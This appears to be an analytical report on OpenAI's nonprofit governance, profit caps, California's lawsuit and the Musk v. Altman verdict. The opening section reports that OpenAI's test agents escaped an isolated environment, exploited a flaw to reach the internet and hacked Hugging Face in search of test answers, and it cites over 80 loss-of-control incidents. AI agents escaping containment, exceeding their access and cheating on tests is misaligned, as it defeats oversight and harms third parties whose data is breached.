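The uproar began on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had thought the test environment was isolated. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the agents exploited an unknown software flaw and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity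 failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

These were experimental models, so the power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack. But the committee also oversees safety practices in the development of models and can require changes to them, so it could have demanded more secure testing. No public account shows whether the committee had examined the test environment beforehand. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, so a board with full management control could have missed it too.

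There is also no public record of the committee halting or delaying any release. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. If so, the committee let a major release go ahead about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by then.

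The lack of a known halt is only weak evidence that the committee is passive. It may have required safeguards privately or found Astra safe enough to release, and the October 2025 terms do not require it to publish its decisions. But outsiders cannot check what it did, and Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### California's lawsuit

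Bonta sued on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit and the PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

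OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, not on the October 2025 terms. Bonta could use both against a company with no nonprofit. The complaint's introduction does not mention the terms or accuse the nonprofit's directors of failing their charitable duties. It refers to the two defendants together as "OpenAI", without separating the company from the charity that is supposed to oversee it.

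Bonta had other options, including reopening the agreement, which EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* urged him to do in May 2026 because of evidence from the Musk trial. Some of his own allegations also relate to the agreement, in which OpenAI agreed to give his office timely information about its operations. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

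Bonta may have chosen the simpler case, since deception and public danger are familiar grounds for a state lawsuit and no court has yet interpreted the terms. His choice also shows that critics in May 2025 were partly too pessimistic about the attorneys general. He can sue the PBC directly when it harms or misleads the public, though these laws do not let him make it put its mission before profit.

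Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made from those practices. If he wins, the court may impose limits on testing that the nonprofit's own committee already had the power to require.

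## Money and mission: what the nonprofit gave up and what it received

Mowshowitz's second condition was that the nonprofit should get a share of the profits worth as much as its old interests. In May 2025 he wrote that "most of the net present value" of OpenAI's future profits belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit reportedly had only about 2% of the for-profit's equity, according to Not For Private Gain, but it also had a right to everything above the profit caps.

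### How the caps divided the profits

Matt Levine, who writes the Bloomberg newsletter Money Stuff, described the order of payment in *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), using figures from the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, and OpenAI's profits would go out in four bands:

| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $194 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
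| Next $17.3 billion | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| From there to the cap | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Above the cap | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Levine did not know where the last band began. He supposed that Microsoft could earn at most ten times its investment, or $137.5 billion. Microsoft would then reach its limit once OpenAI had made about $272 billion in total.

More exact figures came out in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law who testified for Musk, said that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay off all the capped claims. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that Microsoft's share of this was $92 billion, about seven times its investment. The nonprofit's own capped claim was $6.08 billion. Levine's figure for Microsoft's cap was too high, but his total was very close.

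Under the agreement, investors' claims would also grow by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI paid them. Schizer pointed out that these increases would come out of the nonprofit's share.

Mowshowitz's claim about present value depends on the chance of enormous profits. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has a 90% chance of making $200 billion over its lifetime and a 10% chance of making $5 trillion. With $272 billion in capped claims, the nonprofit will probably get nothing, but it can still expect an average of about $473 billion of the $680 billion in expected profits, or 70%. If the chance of the $5 trillion outcome is only 2%, the nonprofit's expected share falls to about a third.

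In October 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures comes from profits above $1 trillion. If so, the nonprofit owned most of the value. He gave no forecast to support this. Lovely had used an economist's assumptions about AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, which would have supported Mowshowitz's claim, but Mowshowitz called the calculation "deeply silly".

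### The dispute over whether caps still made sense

Altman justified dropping the caps by saying there would be many AGI companies instead of one. If they compete, none is likely to make the vast profits OpenAI expected in 2019, so the nonprofit gives up little. Roon similarly wrote that the caps came from a time when people thought AGI development would be "more singular than it actually is". He added that people should be discussing when Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, would need profit caps.

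Mowshowitz replied that profit caps make sense in any oligopoly, where a few companies each have significant market power. He argued that caps would be pointless only under nearly perfect competition, with interchangeable products, and would do no real harm there because profits would be low.

Mowshowitz is right that profit caps can make sense without a single dominant company. A company could make $275 billion over its lifetime while facing strong rivals. Nvidia was worth almost $5 trillion in October 2025, as Lovely noted in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, so investors expected it to earn far more than that. But in an oligopoly, caps put a company at a disadvantage because it must compete for capital with uncapped rivals. That disadvantage is a better argument for removing the caps than the one Altman gave.

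Lovely found another problem with Altman's reasoning. In *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he pointed out that caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well. Investors would have had little reason to fight the caps if they thought trillion-dollar profits were out of reach, so their reported objections suggest that they saw a real chance of such profits.

Investors could also have disliked the caps for their complexity. Levine explained that anyone buying ordinary OpenAI stock would first have to work out what Microsoft's unusual claim was worth, which would make the stock harder to sell. Lovely doubted that complexity bothered investors more than the limit on their returns. The trial figures support him, because OpenAI's valuation in spring 2025 was $300 billion, already more than the $275 billion in capped claims, so the limit was not a remote concern.

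SoftBank's behavior fits this too. Wiblin read its press release as showing that it had insisted only on removing the profit caps and receiving shares in a PBC, not on ending nonprofit control. According to Lovely, SoftBank had approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment by the time the recapitalization closed in October.

### What the nonprofit received

In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged its old interests for a 26% stake in the PBC. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion, much more than the roughly $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January. Lovely, who had predicted tens of billions, attributed the difference to the sharp rise in OpenAI's valuation.

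The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI described the extra equity only as "significant". Lovely cited a report in The Information that the warrant could bring the nonprofit hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a $5 trillion valuation.

A simple example shows when the exchange helps the nonprofit. It assumes that investors' capped claims total $272 billion, Levine's illustrative figure. It also assumes that the nonprofit gets all profits above that amount under the old rule and 26% of all profits under the new one.

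| OpenAI's lifetime profits | Nonprofit's share, old rule | Nonprofit's share, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $1,300 billion |

The two rules give the nonprofit the same amount when total profits are about $368 billion, because subtracting $272 billion then leaves 26% of the total. The nonprofit is better off with stock if profits are lower, but stock gives it 74 cents less of every dollar above that point.

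The example leaves out several things that matter:

- **Later investors.** Levine wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (2025) that every investor's returns had been capped "until recently". If newer investors had no caps, they would have shared the profits above $272 billion, leaving less for the nonprofit under the old rule. Under the new rule, selling more shares dilutes the nonprofit's 26%.
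- **The warrant.** It would narrow the gap at the top of the table, by an amount that depends on its undisclosed terms.
- **The order of payment.** By Levine's figures, the nonprofit would have received about $5 billion before investors reached their caps. It would have had to wait for almost everything else, while a shareholder can collect dividends or sell stock much sooner.
- **Discounting.** Money that arrives late is worth less today, which hurts whoever is last in line. The 20% annual increases protected investors from delay at the nonprofit's expense. Five increases would raise $272 billion of unpaid claims to about $677 billion, and the break-even point to about $915 billion.

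Mowshowitz thought Levine's figure was too low even in 2024. A higher figure would weaken his case by leaving less for the nonprofit, but he still considered it obvious that most of the future profits had belonged to the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain said the exchange would be welcome if the stock and warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, but called this unlikely. It could not check because OpenAI had not disclosed the current caps or the warrant's terms. It also raised the concern that tying the warrant to a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years would reward the nonprofit for favoring speed over caution. OpenAI's wording was "after 15 years". If that means only the price at the end of the period counts, the warrant gives the nonprofit much less reason to favor speed.

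### The charge of theft

Mowshowitz called the exchange potentially the largest theft in human history. He left the full calculation to others, but put the loss at more than $250 billion even if the nonprofit's new control rights were as strong as its old ones. He thought there was a plausible case for more than $500 billion.

He also published a correction. He had first believed that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share of the profits, but it included that share. This matters to his estimate because, if the whole company was worth $500 billion and the nonprofit kept $130 billion, the nonprofit cannot have lost more than $370 billion. A loss of $250 billion would mean that its old claim was worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company.

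A rough check using Levine's method gives a smaller loss. Levine had treated OpenAI's valuation as its total future profit and divided it among claimants in the order they would be paid. At a valuation of $500 billion, investors' capped claims would take about $269 billion, leaving $231 billion for the nonprofit. The nonprofit received stock worth $130 billion and a warrant that its tax filing seems to value at about $27 billion, so by this estimate it lost about $74 billion. If investors' claims had already grown by 20%, the loss would be about $20 billion.

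This method probably understates the loss, because a single average hides the small chance of enormous profits, where the nonprofit's old claim was most valuable. It also ignores any uncapped shares held by newer investors, which by itself would overstate the loss. Mowshowitz's estimate could be right if most of OpenAI's value lies in its most extreme outcomes, but he did not establish it.

One of Mowshowitz's supporting arguments seems mistaken. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft held 32.5% before "recent funding rounds" and about 27% afterward. Mowshowitz took the 32.5% to exclude the nonprofit's interest, calculated that Microsoft should have ended up with 24%, and suspected that it had gained shares at the nonprofit's expense. But the figure excluded the new funding, not the nonprofit, so it is not evidence of such a transfer.

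#### Whether the old structure was holding OpenAI back

The best defense of the exchange is that a smaller share of a more valuable company can be worth more than a larger share of a less valuable one. *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* gives the example of a company worth $30 billion under an awkward nonprofit structure and $100 billion without it. A nonprofit that trades the company for 40% of the new shares ends up with $40 billion, $10 billion more than before.

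A much smaller improvement would have been enough. By the same rough method, and without the 20% increase, the nonprofit broke even if OpenAI would have been worth about $426 billion under the old structure, 15% less than its actual valuation. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the old structure would have lowered the valuation far more, because investors since late 2023 had basically bet on OpenAI becoming a normal company.

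Mowshowitz accepted that future investors might need uncapped shares, but he saw no reason to lift the caps on earlier investments. Lifting them, he wrote, gave those investors "hundreds of billions in value in exchange for nothing". Levine had also noted that OpenAI could become an ordinary for-profit without converting Microsoft's claim, although this would be messy.

"In exchange for nothing" goes too far, though, because Microsoft gave up its power to block the restructuring and its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI got something for the concession, but the nonprofit bore much of the cost. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago finance professor whom Lovely quotes, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising. That is true of the first investors, but Microsoft's cap was only about seven times its investment.

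#### What the attorneys general accepted

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object, which is evidence against the charge of theft. They could see confidential documents, and Delaware had its own financial adviser. But a decision not to object is weaker than a finding that the price was fair. In the California memorandum, the nonprofit's board declared the recapitalization fair and said it had disclosed everything relevant. Bonta relied on those statements and kept his right to act later.

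Lovely thought the decision was more political than legal. The legal experts he interviewed told him that OpenAI should have to prove the change would advance its mission, but both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI had become very powerful. He had no direct evidence that politics decided the matter. Mowshowitz's word "theft" is best read as a moral judgment about a trade the nonprofit's own board approved, since no court has found that anyone stole from the charity.

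### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk made a similar accusation in his lawsuit, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit.

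OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had donated without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. DW reported that Altman denied trying to "steal a charity" and testified that if OpenAI did well, "the nonprofit will do even better". His testimony about the nonprofit fits the old structure better than the new one, because the nonprofit previously stood to gain more than anyone else above the caps. Its stock now rises at the same rate as other shareholders' unless the warrant pays out.

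On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued after the three-year time limit. Their verdict was only advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed and dismissed both claims as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

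The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a trust or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not reach OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

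The verdict protects OpenAI from Musk's claims, but it is not evidence that the nonprofit got a fair price. Schizer's figures from the trial are more useful for judging that. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI called three experts to rebut his testimony, but they addressed his criticism of OpenAI's practices and governance.

### Whether the money serves the mission

Mowshowitz's third condition was that the nonprofit spend its money on making AGI go well. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organizations. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like the marketing for OpenAI that he had feared.

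Mowshowitz took the next pledge more seriously. When the recapitalization closed, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to help society withstand the risks of AI. He thought the health work was worthwhile but "highly off mission". Resilience could include valuable safety research, but Altman's description also covered cybersecurity and economic effects, and Mowshowitz called it "infinitely broad".

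He may be drawing the mission too narrowly, since using AI to cure diseases is a fairly direct way to benefit humanity. But many other funders pay for medical research, and few have the Foundation's combination of money and legal power over a leading AI company. Lovely suggested that an independent nonprofit with $150 billion could campaign for binding safeguards on advanced AI, in the United States and internationally, which would be closer to the original purpose.

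The Foundation also has a conflict of interest, since nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might avoid funding safety research that exposes costly problems in OpenAI's models. It might also prefer job-training programs that teach people to use ChatGPT.

The New York Times obtained the Foundation's first tax filing since the recapitalization and reported on 1 December 2026 that the Foundation had about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. A year earlier the nonprofit had about $14 million on hand. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the breakdown as $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, apparently the warrant.

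The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets. The comparison is a little unfair because it had held its new stock for only two months and must sell shares or borrow against them before it can use them to fund grants. It also had few staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no full-time staff at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to GeekWire. He did not know of any grants either, although the filing shows some.

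Spending has since risen quickly. The Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months before December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars, according to ITHome's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. Even at that pace, it would take almost 17 years to commit $25 billion. Mowshowitz had written that the pledge could make a real difference if the Foundation spent it "in short order", but much less if it became an endowment paid out slowly. The totals do not show how much of the $1 billion is for AI safety, so they are better evidence of the Foundation's speed than of its loyalty to the mission.
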